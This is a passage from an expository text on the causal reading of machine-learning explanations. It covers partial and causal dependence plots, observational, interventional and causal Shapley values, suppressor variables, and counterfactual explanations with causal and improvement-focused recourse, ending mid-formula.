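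Adding an input to the model can bias the estimate even if that input comes before X. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of whether one person's civic engagement encourages another's. Each person's character affects both their own engagement and whether the two become friends, so friendship is a collider even though it comes first. Looking only at friends, or adding friendship to the model, can make their engagement correlate even if neither influences the other. If friendship also directly affects the second person's engagement, leaving it out biases the estimate too, so neither including nor omitting it is safe without measuring their characters.

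### Causal dependence plots

Holding the other inputs fixed is sometimes impossible even in principle. Nobody can change a country's population while its total income and its income per head both stay the same. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen propose a plot that lets the other inputs change when X does. The analyst first states a causal model of how the inputs affect one another. For each record and each value of X, the method calculates what the other inputs would have been, keeping that record's noise terms, and runs the predictive model on the result. Averaging over the records gives a *total dependence plot*. Resetting the other inputs to their recorded values before running the predictive model gives a *natural direct dependence plot*, which Loftus and colleagues prove is identical to the partial dependence plot. A third version shows only the part of the change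 in the prediction that passes through other inputs.

In the example with f(X, M) = 2M, raising X by one raises M by one, so the total dependence plot rises by two, matching the real effect. The plot is also correct when there is a hidden variable U, because the prediction changes by 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. It is correct in both cases because nothing confounds X with M or Y, and the stated causal model is right about how M responds to X. The separate plot for the direct effect is still wrong.

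Loftus and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented system in which parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salaries S:

F = 2P³ + noise,  S = F − P² + noise.

If parental income (P) rises from 0.5 to 1, the average salary rises by 1 in total, but it would fall by 0.75 if funding (F) stayed fixed. For a random forest trained to predict salaries from P and F, the total dependence plot for P rises roughly as the true total effect does. The partial dependence plot rises only weakly, so an analyst who saw only this plot might conclude that parental income hardly matters. The plot is also wrong as an estimate of the direct effect, which is negative.

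The choice of plot can matter as much with real measurements. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on the levels of proteins and related molecules in human cells to predict one protein, p44/42, from the others. When they raised the network's input for another protein, PKA, the prediction rose in the plot that let the other molecules respond and fell in the plot that held them fixed. Neither plot shows what would happen in a cell, because both describe only the network.

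Loftus and colleagues note that their theorem about partial dependence plots concerns the model's output, which need not match the real outcome. In an earlier version of their paper, they fitted a linear regression to a simulated system in which Y depends on X through X² and X⁶. The regression's total dependence plot looked cubic, which was accurate for the regression but not for the system. A wrong causal model of the inputs is a separate source of error. If several causal models seem plausible, the analyst can draw the range of curves they produce, for instance by including and then leaving out an effect of parental income on school funding.

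### When a response indicates a direct cause

A complete causal diagram is often unavailable. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask what an analyst can conclude without one. For an input that is either 0 or 1, they take the change in prediction when the input goes from 0 to 1 with all the others fixed, and average it over the records. This is the difference between the two points of a partial dependence plot. They prove that it is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of Y, under four conditions:

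- The data are *faithful* to the causal diagram, so variables are independent only where the diagram implies it and not because two effects happen to cancel.
- The model reproduces the probabilities P(Y | X) exactly.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the inputs is an effect of Y.

The last condition requires much less knowledge than a full diagram. A biologist may know that gene activity affects the amount of a protein and not the reverse, without knowing how the genes affect one another. However, the result covers only direct causes. An indirect cause gets a response of zero, so a zero does not mean that changing the input would have no effect.

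Cheng and colleagues allow unobserved variables only if each hidden direct cause of Y has a cause or an effect among the inputs. These inputs then also get a nonzero response, and they count them as acceptable substitutes for the hidden cause. This standard is too loose for someone who wants to act on the model, because it would accept wet ground as a substitute for the weather in the earlier forecasting example. Some inputs that are neither direct causes nor substitutes can also get a nonzero response.

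They tested this on random causal diagrams with 10,000 simulated cases each. Without hidden variables, the inputs with nonzero responses agreed with the true direct causes more than 90% of the time. With six hidden direct causes that had no stand-in, agreement fell to about 70%. The models' accuracy was then about 65%, down from about 80% with two such causes. Low accuracy can therefore be a sign that the responses are unreliable, but an accurate model can also respond to inputs that aren't direct causes. In simulated car insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate at predicting the cost of a claim for the driver's own car. The six largest responses of the logistic regression all belonged to direct causes, such as damage to the car. In the random forest, the fourth and fifth largest responses belonged to the severity of the accident, which is not a direct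 cause in that system.

### Combinations of inputs that do not occur

Setting one input to the same value in every record can create impossible cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where changing only one of them produces pregnant men. The model still returns a prediction for them, but no data support it. Pearl's formula has the same problem, because the data give no value for E[Y | X = x, C] when x and C never occur together.

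Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends only on the first of two inputs, whose correlation was 0.9, and trained random forests on 200 cases. The predictions depended mostly on the first input where there were data, but on both inputs where one was high and the other low and there were almost no data. In such a region, a tree predicts the average outcome of a neighbouring region that does have data, and some trees use the wrong neighbour. In the ridge example, pairing the values of the two inputs at random, as a partial dependence plot does, raises the squared error from 1.5% to 12.6% of the outcome's variance.

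The usual advice is to avoid these plots in such cases. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends checking how inputs depend on one another before interpreting a model, and interpreting dependent inputs together. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, advises against partial dependence plots when inputs are highly correlated or when the researcher needs causal answers. Avoiding the plots is a sensible default, but it rules out many cases where the back-door formula is most useful. Adjusting for a confounder matters only if the confounder is related to X, and the stronger that relation, the more the plot relies on combinations of values that are rare or missing in the data.

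*Accumulated local effects* plots avoid most of this extrapolation, as *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains. The method divides the range of X into narrow intervals. Using only the records in each interval, it averages how much the prediction changes when X moves from one end of the interval to the other, then adds up these averages along the range. This keeps the edited records close to real ones, but it still holds the other inputs fixed, so when f(X, M) = 2M, the accumulated curve for X is flat, like the partial dependence plot.

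Because the plot depends on predictions for unrealistic cases, someone can also deliberately manipulate it. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) changed models' outputs, mainly for combinations of inputs that rarely occur in real data, so that the plot came out flat. They did this for the driver's age in a model of car insurance claims, and for age and race in a model of reoffending. The altered models appeared neutral but kept nearly all of their original predictions for real people. Under guidance for US insurance regulators, insurers that use tree-based models are expected to supply plots of how each input relates to the outcome, so an insurer could use this method to hide discrimination. An auditor who compared the predictions for real drivers of different ages would still find the difference, since the method leaves most of those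 predictions unchanged.

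## What feature attributions measure

While a response curve follows one input, a feature attribution divides a single prediction among all the inputs, or features. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of heart disease, compared with an average of 10%. An attribution might assign 12 of the extra 20 percentage points to age, 9 to blood pressure and −1 to weight. Whether treating the patient's blood pressure would cut the risk by 9 points depends partly on how the method calculates that figure.

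### The Shapley value

The best-known attributions are *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way for cooperating players to divide their joint winnings. In an attribution, the features are the players, and they divide the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction. Imagine that somebody reveals the features of the case one at a time, and that we update our expectation of the model's output after each one. Each feature gets the change that follows when its value becomes known. This depends on the order, because a patient's weight tells us less once we know their waist measurement. The Shapley value of feature j therefore averages over all orders:

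φⱼ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. The *value function* v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S, and w(S) is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of the properties listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The scores add up to the whole difference, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two value functions are the weighted sum of the separate scores. This uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal, but it does not determine which v to use. A model usually needs a number for every feature, so calculating v(S) means filling in values for the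 features not in S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that how to fill them in is often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

The *observational* version fills in the missing features from real cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The *interventional* version takes them from all cases, whether or not those cases resemble the one in question. Writing R for the remaining features,

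v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

This breaks any dependence between the known features and the missing ones. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes it as the most common choice. The *causal* version, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed, uses the values that the missing features would take if somebody set the known ones from outside:

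v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The word "interventional" refers to changing the numbers that go into the model, such as a patient's recorded blood pressure. Nobody changes the patient's actual blood pressure, and the method uses no information about what would happen if somebody did.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model ignores x₂ completely. Both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and we want to explain the prediction for the input (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the two scores must add up to 1. Once we know x₁, the expected output is 1 whether or not we also know x₂. The versions can therefore differ only in v({2}), the expected output when we know x₂ alone:

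φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − v({2})) and φ₂ = ½(v({2}) − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½v({2}).

| Version | Source of the missing x₁ | v({2}) | Scores (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | All cases | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Observational | Cases in which x₂ = 1 | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | What x₁ would be if somebody set x₂ to 1 | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | The same | 0 | (1, 0) |
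| Causal, if a third variable causes both | The same | 0 | (1, 0) |

The observational version gives x₂ a score of 0.4 because learning that x₂ is 1 leads us to expect a high x₁. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that, of the two versions, only the interventional one guarantees a score of zero to a feature that never changes the output. *Null importance* (2026) concludes more generally that what a zero score means depends entirely on the value function.

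For a linear model in which feature j has coefficient βⱼ and mean μⱼ, the interventional version gives the feature a score of βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ). This is how much the model's prediction changes when the feature moves from its mean to its actual value and the other features stay fixed. It is also the difference in height between two points on the feature's partial dependence plot (see the previous section). The score equals a real effect only under the same conditions as the plot, including the back-door condition.

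When features interact, attribution scores don't match even the model's own response to a change. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and we explain the prediction for (1, 1) by comparing it with the prediction for (0, 0), each feature gets a score of ½ by symmetry. But returning either feature alone to 0 lowers the prediction by 1, twice that feature's score.

### The case for changing only the model's inputs

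SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, grew out of a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee that defined the value function using observational averages. These are hard to compute, so the software approximated them with interventional averages, which are identical if the features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation for dependent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, objected that the interventional averages were already the right quantity.

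Janzing and colleagues treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. The two normally match, but an experimenter can change a number without changing the person. If the experimenter sets some of the numbers, the others keep their usual joint distribution, because no input inside the computer responds to another. Averaging the output over that distribution gives the interventional value function, which requires only the causal knowledge that inputs cause outputs. The "real system" whose responses they describe is the model itself, and they stress that they make no claim about causes outside the computer, where the predicted attribute may even be a cause of the features.

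Their main example has two binary features that are always equal, and a model that returns the first. For the input (1, 1), the observational version gives each feature a score of ¼, so a nonzero score does not prove that the model depends on a feature. Shapley's guarantee that a feature which adds nothing gets zero still holds, because it applies to v. In the observational version, knowing the second feature changes v, although changing that feature never changes f.

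Janzing and colleagues also tested the two versions on linear models, using simulated data with three and ten features and measurements from smartphone sensors. The interventional scores came closer to the known contributions. This result adds little to the argument. They defined the known contribution of feature j as βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is also the formula for its interventional score, so only sampling error could have made the interventional scores less accurate than the other version's.

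### Impossible inputs and the purpose of an explanation

The usual objection to the interventional version is that, like partial dependence plots, it runs the model on impossible inputs. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, x₂ is below −1 in only about one in 740 real cases where x₁ is 1. When the interventional version holds x₁ at 1, it draws x₂ from all cases, so x₂ is below −1 in 16% of the inputs.

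Two models can give the same output on every real case and still get different interventional scores. This happens with the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ when x₁ and x₂ are always equal. In the binary example, the interventional scores for (1, 1) are (½, 0) for f and (0, ½) for g, while the observational scores are (¼, ¼) for both. Someone auditing one of these models may want to know which feature it uses, but the difference doesn't help someone studying the process behind the data, because it is an arbitrary result of training.

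In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use this distinction to choose between the two versions. They recommend interventional scores for explaining a particular model and observational scores for learning about the data. They illustrate the choice with three datasets.

The first comes from a US health survey of 25,535 people. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI) but still calculated its score. The interventional score was zero. The observational score was nonzero because BMI correlates with the features in the model, and the scores of those features fell. Adding BMI to the list of features to explain therefore changed the observational explanation, although the model stayed the same. Chen and colleagues suggest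 this could help detect bias, since a model can rely indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, but they note that a simple check of correlations can also reveal this.

An accurate explanation of a model can still be bad advice. In the same model, higher blood pressure and a larger waist lowered the predicted risk of death. The interventional scores describe this behavior correctly, but they give no reason to think that raising someone's blood pressure would lower their actual risk.

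The second dataset contains loans from the lending site LendingClub. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and replaced up to ten of them in turn with the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale they used, so replacing a feature with its average changes the prediction by exactly its interventional score. The test also measured only the model's prediction, and an applicant with a lower predicted risk is not necessarily more likely to repay.

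For the third, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by their average scores. The observational ranking found more of the 40 true genes at every point in the list, although both rankings did better than chance. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, sometimes the wrong one, and drop the rest. Observational scores spread the credit over the group, so the true gene still gets some. The elastic net, which biologists use more often for this task, spreads the credit itself by giving several correlated genes nonzero coefficients.

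Being "true to the data" was enough to help find causes here because the simulation included all the causes of the response among the inputs, and the response did not affect any gene. In real data, a gene that is only an effect of the response could rank as high as a cause. In the worked example, the observational scores are (0.6, 0.4) whether x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₁ or something else causes both.

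### Adding causal knowledge about the features

Causal Shapley values do distinguish these cases, because the analyst specifies how the features affect one another. Heskes and colleagues describe a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. For an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 °C, the model's predictions are the same, and so are the interventional scores. But 13 °C is cold for autumn and warm for winter. Since the season affects the temperature, the causal version attributes a decrease in the prediction to winter and an increase to the unusual warmth.

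The method also splits each score into a direct part, which is the effect of setting the feature while the distribution of the other missing features stays the same, and an indirect part, which comes from how those features respond. In the bicycle example, the whole score for season is indirect. The interventional version leaves out indirect effects by construction, so it would give a score of zero to a genetic marker that raises a patient's predicted risk only through blood pressure.

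The analyst only has to put groups of features in causal order and say, for each group, whether its members correlate because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The analyst does not need a complete causal diagram. In *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur applies this to real bicycle rentals, putting the long-term trend first, the time of year second, and temperature, humidity and wind last.

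A causal Shapley value can still differ from the effect of changing a feature. Suppose that x₂ causes x₁ in the earlier example, f = x₁. Setting x₂ to 1 in the real world would raise both x₁ and the prediction to 0.8 on average. But the causal Shapley value of x₂ is 0.4, because the method averages over the orders in which features are set, and in half of them x₁ is already fixed when x₂ is set. An *asymmetric* variant uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, so it gives x₂ 0.8 and x₁ the remaining 0.2.

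The asymmetric variant has a drawback too: its scores can depend on the order of two features even when neither affects the other. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins shows heads. When it returns 1, each coin gets a score of ¼. If the analyst then declares that the first coin comes before the second but doesn't affect it, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first coin and ½ for the second. Heskes and colleagues think that the better variant depends on the context, since people sometimes weigh several scenarios and sometimes blame the first cause in a chain.

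The versions so far explain the model's output f(X), whereas *do-Shapley values* explain the real outcome Y, using v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats "causal Shapley value" as another name for them, but the value function of Heskes and colleagues contains f, so the two can differ when the model is wrong about the effect of a change. Do-Shapley values come closest to the causal requirement of the versions here because they average real effects, but they also require the most knowledge. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* calculates them from a structural causal model that an analyst builds from expertise or learns from data. It compares its estimates with the true values in the learned causal model, which tests the calculation but cannot show that the learned model matches the real system.

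If every feature is an effect of the outcome, as when a model diagnoses a disease from its symptoms, all do-Shapley values are zero. This is the right answer for someone looking for a treatment, but it is useless to someone who wants to know which symptoms were evidence of the disease.

### Choices in other attribution methods

Attribution methods that do not use Shapley values also depend on such choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* organises the field by five of them:

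- The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent.
- The reference is the input or distribution to which the method compares the case.
- The path is the route from the reference to the case. *Integrated gradients*, for example, usually adds up the slopes of the model along a straight line.
- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as close to the case. *LIME* samples such inputs and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.
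- The conservation rule governs how a method such as *layer-wise relevance propagation* passes a total score backwards through a neural network.

Each choice can change the attributions. For f = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (½, ½) with the reference (0, 0), but (0, 1) with the reference (1, 0), because only x₂ then differs from the reference. Both results are correct for their own reference. In practice, the differences are large. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and offers researchers a ten-item checklist for reporting theirs. Reporting these assumptions lets a reader work out what a score means, but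 does not supply the missing causal knowledge.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose an outcome y equals a signal z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature measures the signal with noise, and the other measures only the noise:

y = z, x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = the same noise.

The predictor x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly because subtracting x₂ removes the noise. Yet x₂ is statistically independent of y, so a model with only x₂ could do no better than guess. Such a feature is called a *suppressor variable*. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the weights of 1 and −1 suggest that both features contribute equally.

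The scores look even stranger when z = 1 and the noise is −1, so that x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. The model correctly predicts 1. With symmetric noise, both features have a mean of 0, so the interventional scores are (0, 1), and x₂ gets all the credit even though it is unrelated to the outcome. The observational scores are (½, ½) because x₁ = 0 alone leaves both outcomes equally likely and x₂ alone gives no information about y, but together they determine it.

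Suppressors are plausible in ordinary data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's age. Age then gets a score, and a doctor may conclude that it affects the risk of the disease. In images, a watermark that carries no information about the class may still help a model remove a disturbance from other pixels, according to *Feature salience* (2026). A developer who saw the watermark highlighted might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to recognise the class by it.

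*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what common methods do in a slightly more general version of this problem, where the two features' noise is correlated but not identical. The analysis uses the best possible classifier, so the results are not due to poor training.

| Method | Basis of the score | Nonzero for the suppressor |
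|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the model's output | yes |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling the feature | yes |
| Partial dependence | Average prediction over edited records | yes |
| Shapley values, interventional and observational | Average change in expected output | yes |
| LIME | Slope of a simple model near the case | yes |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes along a path from a reference | yes |
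| Counterfactual explanation | Nearest input with a different decision | yes |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | no |
| FIRM | Variation of the average output with the feature, across real cases | no |

Ranking the features by weight does not solve the problem, because the suppressor can rank above the only informative feature. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in x₁ and the noise in x₂, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight of the informative feature.

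The bottom two methods in the table succeed because they use each feature's own relation to the output in real data. In the simple example, x₂ has zero covariance with the output z.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) also found this problem in experiments, reported in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 100 datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images in which the upper left and lower left corners contained information about the class. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the disturbance from the upper left. With a strong signal, linear classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The researchers measured how often each attribution method scored an informative pixel above an uninformative one, where guessing gives 50%. LIME and two methods based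 on shuffling pixels reached only about 60%, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, and Pattern and FIRM came close to 100%. Some methods gave the uninformative upper right corner more credit than the informative lower left.

The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, which is close to what Pattern and FIRM calculate, so they score well partly because of how the benchmark defines importance. The results are better evidence that commonly used methods measure something other than this association, and that the difference is large even for a simple, accurate model.

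### Are these scores wrong?

Defenders of the common methods can reply that a score for a suppressor is faithful to the model. The predictor x₁ − x₂ depends on x₂ and would make errors without it. Chen and colleagues hold that the goal in most applications is to explain the model itself, and the interventional scores are correct for that goal. They would also pass standard tests of faithfulness, which remove a feature and check whether accuracy falls.

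Haufe and colleagues accept that accuracy falls, but argue that such tests miss the same problem as the methods they assess. People use attributions to decide whether to trust a model, to look for scientific discoveries and to choose what to change in the world. Haufe and colleagues argue that for all these uses, a nonzero score should at least imply that the feature is associated with the outcome. They call this the *statistical association property*. A developer who only wants to delete unused features does not need this property, since deleting a suppressor would harm the model.

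The meaning of "using" a feature is also less clear than the reply suggests. Editing x₂ in a record changes the prediction, but changing the source of the noise in the world shifts x₁ and x₂ equally, so their difference and the prediction stay the same. Haufe and colleagues apply this to hiring. A model may put weight on a protected attribute because it treats the groups differently or because it is removing a difference between them that is unrelated to job performance, and one cannot tell which from the weight alone.

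No method that looks only at the model can show whether changing a feature would change the real outcome. Suppose that, in another world, x₁ and x₂ are independent causes and y is set to x₁ − x₂. The best predictor is again x₁ − x₂, and its interventional scores for any input are the same as before if the features have the same means, but in this world changing x₂ does change the outcome. Distinguishing the two worlds requires data on how the features relate to each other, and often causal knowledge as well.

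The statistical association property is an imperfect guide to causes. It rules out suppressors but permits proxies such as yellow fingertips. It can also rule out a real cause. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y be their product. Neither feature is associated with y on its own, although changing the sign of either one changes the sign of y. A method that considers each feature separately, such as Pattern, would give both a score of zero.

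### Scoring features in their causal context

Martin and Haufe want to keep such joint effects without giving credit to suppressors. They trace the problem to colliders, such as the glucose reading in their breakfast example from the previous section. Because a large breakfast can also explain a high reading, ordinary observational Shapley values give the breakfast a negative score. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues do the same, because they still explain a model that has learned this pattern.

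Their alternative, *cc-Shapley* (for "causal context"), observes the feature of interest but intervenes on the others. It replaces v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) in Shapley's formula with

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

If somebody sets the glucose reading from outside, the reading is no longer evidence about its causes, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and gets a score of zero. Information about breakfast contributes to the score for glucose instead, since a reading of 135 is more alarming in a patient who ate little. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature always gets a score of zero if no open path connects it to the outcome in the causal diagram. In the example where y is the product of two features, both are connected to y and both get a nonzero score.

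However, the scores need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. In the earlier suppressor case with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the suppressor now gets 0, as it should. The informative feature gets ½, the average of its contribution when nothing else is known (0) and its contribution once somebody has fixed x₂ (1). The scores therefore add up to ½, although the prediction differs from the average prediction by 1.

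Martin and Haufe first tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. They measured how a feature's coefficient changed when they took one other feature into account. When that other feature acted mainly as a collider, conditioning on it usually moved the coefficient far from its original value, while intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. The method used causal diagrams that an algorithm inferred from the data. Such inference is possible in linear systems with the kind of non-Gaussian noise they used, but not in general.

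In a simulated diabetes dataset with BMI, blood glucose and average blood sugar, ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI appear to lower the risk of diabetes, while cc-Shapley values made it appear to raise the risk. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal diagram to predict the level of one protein, PKA. Considered alone, higher levels of another protein, PKC, were associated with slightly higher levels of PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. The simulated result is convincing because the right answer is known. For the proteins, Martin and Haufe compared the scores with simple associations, and agreement with an association does not show how changing PKC would affect PKA.

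The cc-Shapley method observes the feature of interest and never sets it, so the resulting value is not meant to measure the effect of changing that feature. Glucose gets a high score as a sign of diabetes, although lowering a patient's reading would not remove the disease. Yellow fingertips would still get some credit for predicting gum disease even if the features included smoking. The score gives equal weight to the two orders in which these features can be added, and fingertip colour contributes nothing when smoking is fixed first but does contribute when it comes before smoking.

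The method also needs a causal diagram without hidden common causes, which is rarely available. It fits two models for every feature and every set of other features, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Each feature must mean the same thing in every case. A pixel may show a lung in one X-ray and a rib in the next, so cc-Shapley cannot be applied directly to images.

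## Counterfactual explanations as advice to act

From a feature attribution, a rejected loan applicant can learn how much each input contributed to the decision, but not what would have led to a different one. A *counterfactual explanation* supplies this with a statement such as "if your bank balance had been $5,000 higher, you would have got the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced these explanations in 2017. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the definition as a search for the nearest input that receives another decision:

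x* = argmin dist(x, x₀) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀).

Here x₀ is the applicant's record, h is the model's decision, and dist measures how much two records differ, for instance by adding up the changes in all the inputs. Many methods also require x to be plausible, which rules out records that no real person could have.

Such an explanation describes the model correctly by construction, because the model does give the other decision when run on the changed input x*. Wachter and colleagues themselves pointed out that finding x* takes no causal knowledge. Pearl's counterfactuals, by contrast, concern how a real case would have turned out, so Karimi and colleagues suggest calling these explanations "contrastive" instead.

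A counterfactual explanation can be true but unhelpful as advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives the example of a student who fails a calculus exam after answering five of ten multiple-choice questions correctly. It may be true that answering "A" to question 3 and "B" to question 6 would have earned a pass. But knowing this will not help with next week's exam, for which the student needs to learn derivatives and integrals.

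Researchers use *recourse* to mean actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. Reading a counterfactual explanation as recourse assumes that people can change one input without affecting the others. It also assumes that changing the decision changes the outcome that matters, such as whether a loan applicant will repay.

### When changing one input changes others

Karimi and colleagues show what can go wrong with the first assumption. A lender approves a loan if salary + 5 × bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000, which is $25,000 too low. Changing one input at a time, the applicant could close the gap with $5,000 more in the bank or $25,000 more in salary. But people in this invented world save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance:

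balance := 0.3 × salary + U.

*Causal recourse*, the method that Karimi and colleagues propose, searches over interventions instead of inputs. For each intervention, it computes the record that the applicant would end up with, using Pearl's three steps for answering counterfactual questions:

1. *Abduction* recovers the applicant's noise term from the present record. Here U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
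2. *Action* replaces the equation of the variable that the applicant acts on, for example with salary := 85,000.
3. *Prediction* solves the remaining equations with the same noise term, so the balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

A $10,000 raise brings the score to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is exactly enough. The advice that ignored savings was to get a $25,000 raise. The smaller raise is also easier than adding $5,000 to the balance directly, which takes about twice the effort on the scale that Karimi and colleagues use. Their scale divides each change by the variable's range and counts only the variables that the person acts on.

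The same mistake can make advice fail altogether. Suppose better-paid jobs are in a more expensive city, so each extra $1,000 of salary lowers the balance by $200. If the applicant follows the advice and earns $25,000 more, the balance drops by $5,000. The score is then 100,000 + 5 × 20,000 = 200,000, the same as before, and the lender refuses again. Karimi and colleagues describe a similar case in farming, where a model might recommend a higher site for a rice paddy, but if temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the predicted yield may not change.

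They prove that acting on the inputs named in a counterfactual explanation in general leads to the record x* only if those inputs have no effects on other inputs. Otherwise the person must also keep the other inputs from changing. This may be impossible, and even when it is possible, the explanation leaves out the effort required.

Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on a German dataset of bank customers. Their predictive model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow 1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest input that the model did not class as risky was the same man six years older. Causal recourse recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. On their scale, this took 42% less effort than waiting six years. For 50 rejected customers, advice based on the nearest input took on average 39% more effort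 than causal recourse with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree.

Causal recourse could not have required more effort here, because it looks for the action that works with the least effort, and the action based on the nearest input is one of the candidates whenever it is feasible. Only the size of the reduction in effort is informative, and it depends on how effort is measured and on linear equations that the researchers fitted to the data after assuming a causal diagram.

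An analyst also has to decide what kind of intervention an action is. Someone who borrows $5,000 from relatives adds to their balance but keeps their habit of saving, so the analyst should keep the existing equation for the balance and add $5,000 to it. Other inputs, such as a credit score, can change only through their causes, so the analyst should not advise people to change them directly.

Causal recourse is hard to use mainly because it requires the true causal model, including its equations, which people rarely know. Karimi and colleagues reply that anyone who recommends actions makes causal assumptions. Advice based on the nearest input rests on the unstated assumption that the inputs don't affect one another, or that holding them fixed takes no effort. This is a good reason to distrust such advice, but it doesn't make a wrong causal model any safer to use. *Towards Realistic Models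 of Change* points out that ordinary causal recourse also ignores time. The applicant's raise, for example, would take time to produce the extra $3,000 in savings.

### When the decision changes but the outcome does not

Causal recourse drops the first assumption but keeps the second, since it still aims to change the model's decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a favourable prediction Ŷ, from *improvement*, a favourable state of the real outcome Y. It uses *gaming* to mean actions that bring acceptance without improvement.

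Their example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. In an invented population, half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of the vaccinated, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Symptoms match infection status in 95% of people. A logistic regression trained on 2,000 such visitors admits everyone without symptoms and nobody with them. Suppressing symptoms with cough drops takes a visitor 0.1 units of effort, and getting vaccinated takes 0.5.

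Causal recourse recommends cough drops. They change the diagnosis but not the infection, so nobody who follows the advice improves. About 95% of the people the model turned away have Covid. After they take cough drops, the model admits all of them, so its accuracy for this group falls from about 95% to about 5%.

König and colleagues therefore rank actions by their *improvement confidence*,

γ(a) = P(Y_post = 1 | do(a), x_pre),

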